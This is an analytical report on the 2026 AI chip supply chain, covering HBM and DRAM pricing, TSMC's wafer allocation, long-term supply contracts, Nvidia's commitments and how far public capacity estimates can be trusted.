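HBM used to earn much higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a good reason to accept the trade ratio. That changed in 2026. Memory makers sell most HBM under yearly contracts, and Micron had settled the price and volume of its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025. The price of ordinary DRAM then soared. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on contracted HBM, or even passed them.

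Micron's results show how much the balance shifted. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* compares the operating margins of Micron's business units in the quarter that ended in early September with those a year earlier.

| Micron business unit | A year earlier | Fiscal Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 48% | 76% |
| Core Data Center | 25% | 85% |
| Mobile and Client | 29% | 88% |

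Micron's HBM business is part of its Cloud Memory unit, which went from the highest margin of the three units to the lowest, although its own margin rose. The unit also sells ordinary memory to large cloud companies, so the margin on HBM alone could be lower than the unit's 76 per cent.

A company that is short of wafers, however, cares more about profit per wafer than about margin. Suppose a wafer of ordinary DRAM costs $3,000 and sells for $20,000, while a wafer's worth of finished HBM costs $6,000, including stacking and base dies, and sells for $25,000. The HBM has a lower margin, 76 per cent compared with 85, but it earns $19,000 per wafer, which is $2,000 more than the ordinary memory.

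Revenue per wafer is a better test, and it clearly favours ordinary memory. HBM brought in roughly 13 per cent of Samsung's and SK hynix's DRAM sales in the third quarter, if Bernstein's estimates are right. If it used about 22 per cent of their wafers, in line with the industry, each HBM wafer earned only about half as much as an ordinary one, before counting the extra costs of making HBM. These figures are rough, and the wafer share rests on a forecast made in March. But HBM's share of sales would have to be about 22 per cent, rather than Bernstein's 13, for the two kinds of wafer to bring in equal revenue.

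The companies appear to have responded. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK hynix was converting lines to HBM4 more slowly and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM. *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (Evertiq, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter growth to a sharp increase in server DDR5 sales, as HBM4 shipments began in earnest.

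SK hynix still plans to make more HBM4, and said in October that it would bring its M15X fab to full capacity by the end of the year to do so. Moving wafers from HBM to ordinary memory would leave stacking equipment idle, and a supplier that let Nvidia down in 2026 could lose orders in later years, when ordinary memory might be cheap again.

### The price talks for 2027

The makers therefore entered the talks for 2027 in a strong position. They could tell customers that the same wafers would earn more as server or phone memory, so buyers who wanted HBM had to pay enough to keep those wafers in HBM production.

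Reports of the resulting prices vary. HBM prices are usually given per gigabit, an eighth of a gigabyte. According to 박 (2026) in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, people in the industry told the investment bank Cantor in August that SK hynix had set HBM4 at $4 for Nvidia, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD. Earlier rumours put Nvidia's price between $2.50 and $3.

By early October, 快科技 was reporting that Samsung was asking $4, compared with about $1.50 for HBM3E. (That is about 2.7 times the older price, not more than three times, as its headline states.) Son gave a higher range for Samsung, from around $4 to the high $4s. But 권 reported that SK hynix was renegotiating the price of some of its HBM4 and had raised it only to the low $3s. That is hard to reconcile with Cantor's figures unless the cheaper stacks were a separate batch or for other customers. Neither company has confirmed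 any of these prices.

TrendForce's forecast falls within the same range. The company expects the average price of all HBM to rise 121 per cent, from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027. Part of the increase comes from the switch to more expensive products. The price of HBM3E would rise to between $2.30 and $2.50, which is 53 to 67 per cent above the price 快科技 gives. At these average prices, the 288 GB of HBM in a Rubin GPU would cost about $4,000 in 2026 and $8,800 in 2027.

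All three suppliers then announced that they had sold most or all of their 2027 HBM. At the end of September, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said on an earnings call that the company had signed agreements for most of its supply at sharply higher prices, which narrowed the margin gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. SK hynix had finished its talks on price and volume by 28 October. Its finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, also expected the profit gap to shrink significantly, as 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. A day later, Samsung said it had sold all of its 2027 HBM at its target prices and customers were still asking for more.

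SK hynix said customers had requested more than twice what it could supply. That probably overstates the shortage, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much. Customers' design changes are stronger evidence of a shortage. SK hynix told analysts that some customers were choosing shorter stacks so that they could build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The company has planned for a possible move from twelve-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E.

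Moving from twelve-layer stacks to eight-layer HBM4E stacks would save less memory than the one-third cut in layers suggests, because each HBM4E die holds more. If Rubin Ultra's original 384 GB came from eight twelve-layer stacks, each die holds 4 GB. An eight-layer stack would then hold 32 GB, only 11 per cent less than today's 36 GB. Whether the move also saves wafers depends on how much larger the new dies are.

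Micron and SK hynix both spoke of narrowing the profit gap, not closing it, and a rough calculation suggests why. If HBM is 9 per cent of the bits and 13 per cent of the revenue, and sells for $1.74 per gigabit, ordinary DRAM sold for about $1.10 in the third quarter. At a trade ratio of three, HBM at $3.84 brings in as much per wafer as ordinary memory at $1.28, so HBM would earn slightly more before the cost of stacking and base dies. At a ratio of four, the equivalent price is $0.96, and ordinary memory would still be the better use of the wafer.

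## Who gets the capacity, and what do long-term contracts commit?

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to more than double in 2027. TSMC's customers also want far more than it can make, but TSMC has raised its prices much less. For years it has called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and it divides scarce wafers among its customers in private talks.

### Why TSMC doesn't auction its wafers

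If leading-edge wafers were auctioned, AI companies would get most of them. With the example figures used earlier, one wafer yields enough good dies for about 19 accelerators. If each sells for $30,000, the wafer brings in $576,000 of sales, and its $18,000 price is about 3 per cent of that. The same wafer could produce 579 phone processors, which at $100 each would sell for a total of $57,900.

If the foundry quadrupled its price to $72,000, the accelerator designer would spend an eighth of its sales revenue on wafers. It would still have to pay for memory and packaging, but could probably afford all three. The phone chip designer would lose money on every chip unless it raised its own prices steeply.

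C.C. Wei gave much the same reason on TSMC's July earnings call. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan had suggested that a leading-edge foundry should earn more than a memory maker because it has fewer competitors. Wei replied that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and that TSMC did not want to "squeeze them out from the market".

TSMC also has selfish reasons for restraint on price. Wei quoted a customer who said that choosing a foundry was not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, where a dissatisfied shopper can walk to the next store. A designer that has spent years fitting a chip to N3 is stuck with TSMC for that chip, so TSMC could charge it almost anything. But the designer would then have a strong reason to take its next chip to Intel or Samsung. High prices could also drive away phone makers, whose orders TSMC will need if AI spending falls.

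The drawback is that TSMC has to decide which customers go short instead of leaving it to the market. It publishes no rule for this, and a customer that gets too few wafers can't simply pay more to get extra. Lower prices also leave much of the profit from the shortage with TSMC's customers and give them less reason to economise on silicon.

Memory makers have let prices rise much further. The table compares margins for the quarter that ended in June 2026 (July for Nvidia). Gross margin is the revenue left after production costs, and operating margin also deducts research and overheads.

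| | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 67.7% | 60.3% |
| SK hynix | – | about 76% |
| Nvidia | 75.0% | 66% |

SK hynix's margin reached 80 per cent in the third quarter, as calculated from its results and growth rates. TSMC's C.C. Wei joked that he was jealous of an unnamed memory company's 86 per cent gross margin. TSMC is therefore the least profitable of the three, although its customers have the fewest alternatives.

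Memory makers have less reason to hold prices down. Ordinary DRAM is a standard product, so buyers can switch suppliers fairly easily and a maker gains less from goodwill. DRAM prices also collapse in a glut. SK hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and a company with such losses can reasonably argue that it needs boom profits to pay for its next fab. High prices also lead buyers to use less memory where they can.

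But the buyers who drop out are those with the least money, and they may need the capacity more than some who remain. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the shortage has cut electronics manufacturers' margins and made it harder for phone, PC and console makers to avoid raising prices. Higher costs are affecting even Nvidia. It expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2027, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links rising costs to a new pricing strategy for its next financial year.

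### What a customer can promise

Customers can offer a supplier several kinds of commitment, and a single contract often combines them.

| Instrument | What the buyer promises | What happens if the buyer needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Usually nothing binding | The buyer revises the forecast |
| Purchase order | A set quantity by a set date | The buyer may owe a cancellation fee, or the full price once production has started |
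| Prepayment or deposit | Cash in advance, often deducted from later bills | The buyer can lose some or all of it |
| Long-term agreement | Volumes for several years, sometimes with prices or price limits | The two sides often renegotiate |
| Take-or-pay clause | Payment for a minimum quantity, whether or not the buyer takes it | The buyer pays for the shortfall |

Suppose a customer agrees to buy 10,000 wafers a year at $18,000 each, with a take-or-pay minimum of 80 per cent. If it needs only 6,000, it still has to pay for 8,000, including $36 million for the 2,000 it doesn't take. Without that clause, the foundry would have to absorb the loss or sue a customer it hopes to keep.

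Memory makers used to build stock first and sell it at the market price. By October 2025, SK hynix described a market in which customers ordered before production, and some were placing advance orders even for ordinary memory, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. A year later it had a standard form of contract. Its agreements usually last five years, include deposits, and let the price follow the market within an agreed range, according to 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

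The price range makes a deposit more effective. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $10 per gigabyte and puts down a $2 deposit. If the market price falls to $7, the buyer gains by leaving, because it saves $3 and loses only the deposit. If the contract price can fall with the market to a floor of $8, leaving would save only $1 and lose the $2 deposit, so the buyer stays, although the supplier earns less than it had hoped. SK hynix has not published the size of its deposits or the limits of its price ranges, so outsiders cannot calculate how far prices would have to fall before a customer gained by leaving.

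### What SK hynix means by "sold out"

When SK hynix announced its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, it said it had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, including global cloud companies, and was already discussing extensions with some of them, as reported in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). The company had finished talks with about 10 customers when it first described its terms publicly, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*.

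Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that the signed agreements cover more than 50 per cent of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to 권 and 박, executives said on the earnings call that DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting both the signed volumes and the demand they were still negotiating.

These figures describe commitments of different strength. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, separates signed volumes from forecast demand, and adds that SK hynix intends to keep long-term agreements at about the same share of its capacity and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. Because SK hynix has kept nearly half of its output free, "sold out" makes sense here only as a prediction that buyers will take everything it makes.

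The prediction may well be right. Executives told analysts that the volumes under negotiation were based on customers' specific purchase plans and were very likely to become orders, according to 董. Part of the 2027 supply is also more firmly committed than the 50 per cent figure suggests, because SK hynix has settled the price and volume of that year's HBM. But the 50 per cent covers the company's total capacity, not just HBM, and the reports give no signed share for 2029. Five-year agreements signed in 2026 should cover some of 2029's output, but the amount is unknown.

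SK hynix is also preparing for the possibility that demand will disappoint. 권 and 박 report that it is bringing forward construction of new factory buildings but will open their cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Its shares jumped 10.9 per cent on the day of the results but were still worth less than half their mid-year peak, according to Ganglani, who attributes the fall in AI-related shares to fears of a slowdown in AI spending.

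Even a full order book doesn't measure how many chips a company can make. In the bakery example, a hotel could reserve all 100 sponges a day through 2029. That contract would settle who gets those sponges, but the bakery could still buy another oven and sell the extra sponges to other customers, unless the hotel had reserved those too. A memory maker can likewise be sold out and still raise output through better yields, newer processes or new fabs.

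A sold-out input is not necessarily the binding constraint. Buyers could reserve every HBM stack for 2027 and still have too few N3 dies to use them all. The size of a shortage is also hard to judge from a sellout, because capacity sells out whether demand exceeds it by a little or a lot.

### Nvidia's $390 billion

Nvidia has made the largest publicly known commitments. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's 17 November filing. Fortune (2026) gives the two earliest commitment figures in the table.

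| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue for the quarter | Commitments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3bn | $57.0bn | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2bn | $68.1bn | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | $279bn | $96.2bn | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $115.8bn | 3.4 |

Costs are a better comparison than revenue, because Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. Its reported revenue and gross margins imply a cost of sales of about $15 billion in the October quarter of 2025 and $29 billion a year later. The commitments therefore grew from about 3 quarters' worth of costs to more than 13 quarters' worth, or over three years of production at the current rate.

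Most of the increase seems to come from memory. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, attributed the July total mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. This makes the growth a poor measure of how much more hardware Nvidia has secured. For example, if Nvidia switched from one-year to three-year memory contracts and prices doubled, its commitments would rise sixfold even if it bought the same amount of memory each year.

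Shilov also gives a total of $540 billion, but that includes commitments to customers as well as suppliers. The extra $150 billion shouldn't count as reserved chip supply.

Nvidia warned in its filing for the July quarter that it could be left with excess inventory and purchase obligations if demand fell short, according to Hudson Labs. It has already taken a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed, after the US government began in early 2025 to require a licence to export its H20 chip to China. If a tenth of its present commitments became worthless, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, about half of its operating profit for the latest quarter.

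#### What is left for smaller buyers

Large commitments can make supply much less reliable for buyers without contracts. Suppose a factory plans to make 100 units, has promised 85 to customers with contracts and expects to sell the other 15 to smaller buyers. If a yield problem cuts output to 90 and the factory honours its contracts, the smaller buyers get five. A 10 per cent fall in output has cut their supply by two thirds.

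Smaller buyers can also ask for long-term contracts, but many will find the terms hard to meet. Under a five-year contract, a start-up that wants $200 million of memory a year would commit to buying $1 billion. If the deposit were 20 per cent (an illustrative figure), it would have to pay $200 million before receiving any memory, and perhaps before knowing whether its chip would sell.

Contracts also influence what suppliers build next. In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, with the added capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. A smaller chip designer could not use this dedicated capacity without Nvidia's agreement, but it could benefit if Nvidia moved orders there from lines the two now share.

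Suppliers don't publish the orders they turn down, so it is hard to measure how many accelerators smaller companies have lost in this way. The same commitments can also lead suppliers to build factories they would otherwise consider too risky. SK hynix told investors that it would expand according to "confirmed demand", so buyers who can confirm their demand years in advance have the most influence.

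### Inflated orders

Rationing gives customers a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose two designers each need 100 wafers, and a foundry with only 150 divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 and the other orders 100, the first gets the 100 it needs and the second gets 50. Both therefore have a reason to order 200. If they do, each still gets 75, but orders now total 400 wafers when the designers need only 200, which makes the shortage look far worse than it is.

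A deposit discourages this behaviour, because a customer that pays in advance for wafers or memory it doesn't need could lose money. Signed volumes with deposits are therefore much better evidence of demand than requests like those SK hynix reported for HBM.

Total orders can also exceed what customers end up needing when nobody exaggerates. Wei said in July that customers' true forecasts do not add up to a truth. Requiring a deposit doesn't solve this, because each company sincerely believes it will need what it has ordered.

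TSMC therefore estimates demand in two ways, by starting from the market as a whole and by adding up what customers expect to buy. When it inspects data centres, it looks at the building, location, demand and racks, according to Wei.

Such checks can expose orders that are too large or too early. If a customer wants chips for 1,000 racks by next summer but its buildings will have room and power for only 600, the chips for the other 400 would sit in storage. TSMC could make those chips later and give the wafers to another customer in the meantime.

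A half-built data centre is a less useful guide to how many fabs TSMC should build. A fab takes two to three years to build, and many of the data centres that will use its first wafers have not been started. Two chip designers may also be expecting to fill the same data hall, one with GPUs and the other with custom accelerators. And a completed building doesn't show that its owner will earn enough to buy another generation of chips. Wei acknowledged that TSMC's judgement "might not be correct".

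### How firm were contracts in the last downturn?

Chip buyers also signed long-term agreements during the shortage of 2020 to 2022. Demand for phones and PCs then fell, and customers had too much stock.

Memory agreements gave suppliers little protection. In 2021 Micron said more than three quarters of its revenue came from yearly volume agreements. Its revenue still fell by about half, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023. The agreements generally allowed prices to be renegotiated during the year, so a customer could take its full volume and still pay far less for it.

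GlobalFoundries did better with stricter contracts. It renegotiated volumes with some customers, but charged them for reserved capacity they didn't use. Its revenue fell about 9 per cent, from $8.1 billion in 2022 to $7.4 billion in 2023. Contracts explain only part of the difference from Micron, because foundry prices are also much steadier than memory prices and GlobalFoundries sells many chips to carmakers, whose demand held up better.

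Buyers also bore some of the cost of overordering. In mid-2022, Nvidia recorded charges of about $1.2 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations after demand for its gaming products fell.

SK hynix's new agreements resemble GlobalFoundries' contracts more than Micron's old ones because they last for years and include deposits. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, suggests that the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle is giving way, for now, to a contract-based business. But no downturn has tested these contracts yet. The cloud companies among the 14 customers all depend on continued demand for AI, so several could ask for relief at once. SK hynix would then have to choose between enforcing the agreements and keeping the goodwill of customers it needs for the next generation of memory.

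## How good is the public evidence?

SK hynix hasn't published the size of its customers' deposits, and TSMC hasn't published how it allocates its wafers. Outsiders must also estimate most of the physical quantities in the AI chip supply chain, including how many N3 wafers TSMC makes and how many accelerators it can package. Some of these estimates rest on solid accounts, but others come from a single anonymous supplier.

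### Who produces the figures

The table ranks the main kinds of source by how far a reader can rely on them for the things they cover.

| Source | What it can support | What it leaves out | Interests involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts and filings | Revenue, costs, spending, total purchase commitments | Most physical quantities, such as wafers by node | Companies face legal penalties for false figures, but choose how much detail to give |
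| Executives on earnings calls | A company's plans, and whether supply is getting tighter | The size of a shortage | Executives want a high share price, loyal customers and good terms |
| Analysts' models | A plausible range for a hidden number | Direct observation of the factories | Most of the firms sell research, and a dramatic shortage attracts buyers |
| Press reports from unnamed suppliers | Early signs that a plan has changed | How the source knows, and how much of the plan it can see | Suppliers gain if investors expect large orders, and news sites gain readers |

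Auditors test TSMC's annual accounts against its records. Deloitte gives the quarterly accounts a more limited review, and the figures in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) are unaudited. These differences hardly matter here, because nobody disputes TSMC's revenue. The bigger problem is that the published totals combine too many processes. TSMC shipped 3.96 million wafers in the last quarter of 2025, counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one, but that total covers every process from N3 to some that are more than twenty years old.

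Executives know many of the undisclosed figures, so their statements are useful even when they don't include numbers. In January 2026 C.C. Wei told analysts that a customer of one of TSMC's customers had said "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. The unnamed company wanted more chips, and Wei was explaining to investors why TSMC should spend more on fabs, so both had a reason to stress the shortage. The remark is decent evidence that a large buyer was short of something TSMC makes, but it doesn't show whether that was wafers or packaging.

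Companies' short-term revenue forecasts tend to be cautious, because managers would rather beat a target than miss it. In July TSMC forecast third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. Actual revenue was $46.7 billion, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Memory makers have more to gain from exaggeration. They described HBM as scarce during and just after the talks over 2027 prices, when customers who believed them had more reason to accept high prices.

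SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, sell research to investors and chip companies. They would lose clients if they were often badly wrong, but outsiders can't check most of their work, including the SemiAnalysis models that Chiam and colleagues credit for many of their charts.

Epoch AI publishes its data for free, along with its assumptions, so readers can change an assumption and recalculate. The estimates vary with these assumptions. One Epoch AI page places logic fabrication 16 weeks before shipment and estimates that the four big designers used 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 10 weeks, along with other changes, and estimates about 10 per cent.

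Equipment makers often learn of TSMC's plans early, because they have to build the machines. But each sees only its own orders, which customers can postpone. Reporters rarely say whether a source has seen a signed order or only heard about one.

The ranking of sources also depends on the question. TSMC's accounts are enough to establish its revenue last quarter, but they contain nothing about its CoWoS capacity in 2027. An anonymous equipment maker may have evidence of that capacity, such as a purchase order.

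### What nobody publishes

| Hidden quantity | Nearest public information |
|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity | TSMC's forecast of average growth from 2022 to 2027, without a starting figure |
| Utilisation by node | Whether TSMC's overall utilisation rose or fell |
| Wafers allocated to each customer | Sales to the largest customers, without their names |
| HBM wafer starts | Occasional figures for HBM revenue or output growth |

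Analysts fill these gaps with estimates that can look like company disclosures. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) puts TSMC's utilisation at 96.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Neither TSMC's results announcement nor its earnings call includes that figure, so it is probably an outside calculation. According to Focus Taiwan, TrendForce found that the 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full in the same quarter. Both estimates could be right, because the 96.6 per cent figure includes older lines with less work.

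Accounting rules require TSMC to disclose its sales to any customer that provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but let it withhold the customer's name. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Apple-TSMC* that Apple spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, about 20 per cent of the company's revenue. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many N3 wafers Apple received, because Apple also buys chips made on other nodes.

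HBM wafer starts are even harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. To convert that figure into wafers, an outsider also has to guess the price per gigabyte, the amount of memory on each wafer and the yield. If all three guesses are 15 per cent too low, the estimated number of wafers will be 63 per cent too high.

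The accounts also leave out unmet demand. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* roughly estimates demand for leading-edge wafers at 110 to 120 per cent of capacity. The analysts on TSMC's July call assumed 130 to 150 per cent. Both figures may include orders that customers have inflated to get a larger share of supply.

### Estimating N3 wafers from TSMC's revenue

N3 output is easier to estimate because TSMC publishes the node's share of wafer revenue. The second quarter of 2026 is a good example, since the press also published capacity figures for that quarter.

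TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion for the quarter, but some of this came from packaging, testing and other services. Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that wafers made up about 85 per cent of TSMC's revenue. Advanced packaging accounts for much of the rest, and TSMC said in October 2025 that packaging was approaching 10 per cent of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

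If wafers still brought in 85 per cent, wafer revenue in the second quarter was about $34.2 billion. N3's share was 30 per cent, or about $10.3 billion. Dividing by the average price of an N3 wafer gives the number sold:

N3 wafers = total revenue × wafer share × N3 share ÷ price per wafer

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. Epoch AI assumes that an N3 wafer costs between $17,000 and $22,000, with a central estimate of $20,000. The last row of the table allows for a higher price in 2026.

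| Assumed price | N3 wafers in the quarter | N3 wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 | 603,000 | 201,000 |
| $20,000 | 513,000 | 171,000 |
| $22,000 | 466,000 | 155,000 |
| $25,000 | 410,000 | 137,000 |

The highest result within Epoch AI's price range is 29 per cent above the lowest. The other inputs matter less. TSMC rounds N3's share to a whole number, so the true figure could be between 29.5 and 30.5 per cent, which changes the result by less than 2 per cent either way. Failing to remove packaging and other services from revenue makes the result about 18 per cent too high.

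TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives a capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the same quarter, citing supply chain sources. The estimate based on an average price of $20,000 falls inside that range. But TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a lower figure from Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, whose sources said TSMC was starting nearly 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of the year. The estimate would match that figure if the average price were about $22,800.

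The higher price is quite plausible. Epoch AI quotes SemiAnalysis's estimate that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million N3 wafers in 2025. Dividing TSMC's 2025 N3 revenue by that number gives an average price of about $21,600 per wafer, and prices have risen since. This check isn't fully independent, because SemiAnalysis probably also uses TSMC's revenue in its model.

Timing could explain the rest of the gap. A leading-edge wafer takes roughly three months to fabricate, so most of the wafers TSMC sold in the second quarter entered production in the first. If capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month only in the second quarter, most of the extra wafers would appear in third-quarter revenue. A reasonable estimate for second-quarter sales is therefore 450,000 to 510,000 wafers.

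The third quarter shows the risk of using an old price. N3 revenue rose by about 28 per cent, to $13.1 billion on the same assumptions. At $20,000 a wafer, TSMC would have sold 218,000 a month, far more than the 180,000 that the *Economic Daily News* did not expect it to reach until early October. TechNode's sources said TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of the year. If the average price rose by the full 15 per cent, from $22,000 to $25,300, TSMC sold about 173,000 wafers a month, which fits the press figures much better.

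But Global Semi Research, an industry newsletter, puts N3 capacity at 200,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would also fit third-quarter revenue at a price of about $21,800 per wafer. Revenue alone can't show how much of the growth came from extra wafers and how much from higher prices.

### How past forecasts turned out

The next table uses a CoWoS forecast that DIGITIMES made in June 2025 and an HBM forecast that Micron gave investors in September 2024. Sohail (2025), in *TSMC’s 3nm Process Has Entered ‘Golden Period Of Mass Production’*, relayed the N3 forecast from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. The N2 capacity forecast comes from Sohail (2026), *TSMC 2nm monthly production to reach 140000 units in just one year*.

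| Quantity | Forecast | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity, end of 2026 | 88,000 wafers a month | 120,000–140,000 | 27–37% too low |
| Global HBM sales, 2025 | Over $25 billion | About $35 billion | Up to 29% too low |
| N3 capacity, end of 2025 | 160,000 wafers a month | About 128,000–150,000 | 7–25% too high |
| N2 capacity, end of 2026 | 140,000 wafers a month | Nearly 100,000 | About 40% too high |

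The later figures are mostly estimates too. The lower N3 figure is SemiAnalysis's average for the last quarter of 2025, and the upper one is the *Economic Daily News* figure for the first half of 2026. The N2 figure comes from the same newspaper, which in August still expected TSMC to approach 100,000 by the end of the year. The HBM figure is more reliable because it comes from Micron, but it measures sales, so higher prices could explain part of the error.

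DIGITIMES expected CoWoS capacity to grow by 26 per cent in 2026, which implies about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, in line with later estimates. Its outlook for 2026 was wrong. It expected Nvidia's high-end shipments to slow and US export restrictions to reduce sales to China, and it thought a CoWoS shortage was fairly unlikely. TSMC built far more capacity than DIGITIMES had forecast, but Wei still said in July that packaging was limiting customers' growth, so DIGITIMES must have underestimated demand by even more than it underestimated capacity.

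The N3 forecast was too optimistic about timing, probably by a few months. In November 2025 the *Commercial Times* put output at 100,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, which fits estimates based on TSMC's revenue, and expected it to rise by about 50 per cent by the end of December. The newspaper's later figures show capacity reaching at least 160,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

Analysts were also too optimistic about N2 revenue. Qasim and Tyagi found that second-quarter N2 revenue was 51 per cent below the consensus forecast, while N3 revenue was 4.2 per cent above. Small delays have a large effect when production is just starting. If a line is supposed to begin selling wafers in April but starts in mid-May, it loses half of its sales for the quarter, even if it works perfectly from then on.

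The forecasts therefore erred in both directions. Those made more than a year ahead were too low because they missed the growth in AI demand and the suppliers' response to it. Shorter-term forecasts for new production lines were too optimistic because they treated planned dates as if TSMC had already met them. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, and there is a possible exception. The *Economic Daily News* reported in August that N3 output would reach 180,000 wafers a month two to three months earlier than the market expected.

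### How readers misinterpret capacity figures

Multiplying year-end capacity by twelve overstates annual output when capacity is growing, as in the CoWoS estimates earlier. DIGITIMES' figure of 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month would give 1.06 million a year. But it expected industry-wide capacity of 1.31 million wafers in 2026, including 28 per cent in similar processes at other companies, which leaves about 945,000 for CoWoS itself.

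Others treat capacity as if it were shipments, but a factory can make chips that its customer can't sell, or doesn't sell until much later. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 GPUs in stock at the end of 2025. It also estimates that US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s earlier that year. If 29 of these packages fit on each CoWoS wafer, as in the earlier example of an interposer twice the reticle limit, the unsold GPUs used about 45,000 to 48,000 wafers, or roughly 8 per cent of the year's CoWoS supply. None of those GPUs would appear in Nvidia's sales for the year.

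Repetition can also make an estimate look better supported than it is. TechNode took its N3 capacity figure from the Chinese site Icsmart. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm wafer supply for 175000 monthly units remains choked* gives the same range and the same 15 per cent price rise, and credits the *Commercial Times*. The two articles almost certainly have one origin, so the second adds little support for the figure.

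Figures published by well-known sources may also originate elsewhere. The estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month appeared on TrendForce's website, but TrendForce's news team, which works independently of its researchers, took it from the *Economic Daily News*. The newspaper cited unnamed institutional investors. Similarly, The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* repeats Chiam and colleagues' estimates of how much N3 output goes to AI products.

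Models can also be based on earlier estimates. Epoch AI takes its figures for year-end CoWoS capacity from TrendForce, DIGITIMES and the semiconductor website SemiWiki. A journalist who cites Epoch AI to support one of those sources' figures is therefore partly using the estimate as evidence for itself.

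## Which input has limited output, and when?

Epoch AI used estimates like these to work out which input limited accelerator production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of both that year's CoWoS capacity and its HBM (by value), but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that CoWoS and HBM were the main bottlenecks. CoWoS probably was one, but the shares alone can't establish that, and the bottleneck had shifted by early 2026.

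### How Epoch AI calculated the shares

For each input, Epoch AI divides the amount the four designers used by the total supply. It estimates their use from chip sales, multiplying the number of each model sold by the silicon, packaging and memory needed per chip.

Sales figures leave out chips still in production, so Epoch AI adds the change in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories over the year, which it converts from dollars into chips using the estimated cost of the parts. It treats raw materials as mostly HBM. For half-finished stock, it assumes that half the chips are bare logic dies and the other half already contain all three inputs. If a bare die cost $800 and a chip with all three inputs cost $4,800 (illustrative figures), the average would be $2,800, and $280 million of half-finished stock would represent 100,000 chips.

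The supply totals come from three different kinds of data.

| Input | Basis of the estimate | Supply for chips shipped in 2025 | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue by node, divided by wafer prices and scaled up for other foundries | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | Wafers sold |
| HBM | Micron's figures for the world market, $18bn in 2024 and $35bn in 2025 | $31.6bn | Memory sold |
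| CoWoS | Outside estimates of year-end capacity, with steady growth in between | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Capacity, used or not |

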